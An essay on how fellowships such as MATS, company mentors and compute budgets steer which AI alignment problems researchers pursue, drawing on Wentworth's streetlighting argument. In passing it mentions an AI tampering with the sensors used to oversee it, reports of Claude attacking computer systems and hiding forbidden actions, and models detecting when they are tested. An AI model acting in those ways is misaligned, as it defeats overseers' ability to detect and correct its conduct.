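In his post-mortem *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the field has drifted towards the wrong problems. He thinks most researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on, when they should be working on those likely to decide whether humanity survives advanced AI. He compares them to a drunk man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, though he lost them in the park.

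His main explanation is selection. His example starts with two computer science graduates who join MATS or a similar programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. He gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

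As a hypothetical example of how strong this effect could be, suppose 20 of 100 newcomers start on hard problems and 80 on easier ones. Three-quarters of those on easier problems get results and stay, but only a fifth of those on hard problems do. The field gains 60 people working on easier problems and four on hard ones, so the share working on hard problems falls from 20% to 6%, even though nobody told any of them what to study. If the next round's mentors come from the people who stayed, most newcomers will never meet anyone working on the hard problems.

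Wentworth adds that people tend to flinch from hard problems. He imagines Carol, who realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and so keep them from noticing and learning from their mistakes. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. He thinks people about as skilled as a physics postdoc are less likely to do this, because they can see where to start. He has also tried training people and doubts that anything can replace years of technical study. If he is right, no three-month programme can prepare most newcomers for this work, whoever mentors them.

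Several features of MATS fit Wentworth's account. To win an extension, fellows must show strong research potential within weeks, which is harder for someone in Alice's position. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. Applicants to the 2026 megastream are told that projects usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author, and MATS advertises more than 200 papers with over 12,300 citations. Fellows who need a paper have a reason to avoid questions that might not lead to one. The Berkeley department was under the same kind of pressure when it dropped a theorist because his subject made poor thesis projects.

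Still, Wentworth's argument is weak in several places. He assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems and refers readers elsewhere for the case. His examples are imaginary, and he gives no figures on what people work on or who leaves. He also concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, in which case the same selection would help the field.

Two reviews posted under the essay more than a year later disagree about its value. One reviewer argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, since there is little point in choosing an important problem that nobody can make progress on. The reviewer also says Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. In winter 2023–24, 28% of them had or were studying for a PhD and 30% had or were studying for a master's degree, so they were not mostly the ordinary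 undergraduates he describes, though few would have met his standard of a physics postdoctoral researcher. The other reviewer found the essay insightful, particularly on recruitment and flinching, but thought that researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity without trying to solve the whole problem.

The dispute depends largely on whether theory can solve problems in alignment before experiments do. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an earlier essay, argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and that progress in alignment probably would too. For this reason, the essay was sceptical of ARC's mathematical work, though it called interpretability probably the most widely respected direction in the field. On this view, the short programmes are right to favour experiments.

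MATS has included theory. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, was a mentor in winter 2023–24, and both ARC and Demski took fellows in summer 2026. Demski wants applicants with both philosophical and mathematical skill, and warns that someone strong in only one would probably struggle. That warning supports Wentworth's view that few newcomers are ready for such questions. It also suggests that adding theory streams alone would not produce many theorists.

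Fellowships are not the only reason that theory is a small part of the field. According to one comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed agent foundations and then essentially admitted defeat. Many people concluded that any work of that kind was doomed. A fellowship that offered few places in the subject afterwards may have had few mentors to choose from.

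Another defence of the short programmes is that a fellow's first project doesn't fix a career. There is some evidence that people in the field do change direction. Nanda, Conmy and Bilal Chughtai co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in January 2025, and all three signed the DeepMind team's announcement of its new direction that December. But they stayed within interpretability and moved towards problems they could test sooner. They are also established researchers who changed direction as one team. MATS's alumni surveys record whether people still work on alignment, not whether they still work on the same question, so they can't show how often a typical fellow moves from a tractable problem to a foundational one. Comparing fellows' projects with their papers two or three years later would show this.

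### Companies as employers and mentors

AI companies both mentor alignment fellows and hire them afterwards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all supplied mentors to MATS in 2026. Anthropic runs the session where researchers pitch projects to the megastream, and according to the stream's description, its fellows often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a non-profit known for work on AI control. A fellow who wants one of these jobs has a reason to choose a project that a future employer would value, even if nobody suggests it.

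Wentworth thinks companies shape the field by choosing among its ideas. He imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to build highly capable AI and needs a safety strategy. The executive meets two respected thinkers, one who believes alignment is so difficult that nobody should be racing, and another whose views could be stretched to justify carrying on. The company adopts the second thinker's ideas and hires people to develop them. Even if the executive is sincere and no researcher changes their mind, money and jobs go to the approach that suits the company.

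If this happens, fellowships would pass the effect on to newcomers. Companies seem unlikely to pitch many projects on whether they should be building such systems at all. People moving between funders and companies could narrow the range of opinion further. Carlsmith led the team at Open Philanthropy that examined the case for worrying about AI, then left in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. One move is weak evidence, but in a small field the people who fund, mentor and hire often know each other. People raised the same concern about physicists and the defence agencies.

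Companies can also keep the questions relevant, because they see how the newest models behave before anyone else does and some problems only show up in those models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic now needs interpretability to investigate cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Interpretability is also needed because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems. A university student who chose a topic three years ago could not have known about this model, but a fellow with a mentor at Anthropic can start on the problem at once.

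Both effects could occur together, because companies know the most about their own models' failures and also have an interest in which remedies look sufficient. This is why mentors from outside the companies matter. Fellows in MATS's governance and strategy tracks can study the companies themselves. ARC is still trying to explain neural networks systematically, while the interpretability teams at two large companies have turned to problems that yield results sooner.

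Computing costs may increase the companies' influence. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026), or about $50,000 over a month of 21 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). MATS will allow its technical fellows $16,000 a month for computing in 2027, about a third of what the median OpenAI researcher used on AI alone. Some experiments will therefore be practical only for people inside a company or with a mentor who can get them access.

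### How long an alignment agenda lasts

The oldest MATS alumni finished in 2022, so it is too early to look for an effect as long-lasting as the one on NIH's associates. The questions have also changed too quickly for a fellow's first topic to be a good guide to what the field will need ten years later.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it will still study how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. The day after Lindsey's announcement, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that Anthropic's work on whether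 Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested had influenced him. Ideas move between the companies quickly enough that two of the field's largest teams changed direction about a year apart.

A doctoral student who set out in 2024 to reverse-engineer a model completely would now be partway through a thesis on a goal that both teams have made less central. The work might still be valuable, particularly if the companies have given up too soon. Short placements avoid that problem, but what fellows learn about any one agenda may soon be out of date. The placements' lasting effects may come instead from habits such as testing a method against a simple alternative, or from organisations that alumni have founded, such as Apollo.

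AI systems are also changing which parts of research people do. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI says people are "still central" to AI development. The tasks last only a few hours, so the figures are little evidence of whether agents can choose a good research question.

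If agents take over more execution, mentors may need fewer fellows for well-defined projects, the kind that Wentworth's Bob would choose. Fellows might then spend more time on problems that nobody yet knows how to approach. Or mentors might give each fellow more agents and run the same kind of project at a larger scale. It made sense for MATS to give the weight it did to technical execution when choosing empirical fellows for summer 2026. But the agents' success rate doubled in seven months, about as long as that round took from its application deadline in January to its end in August.
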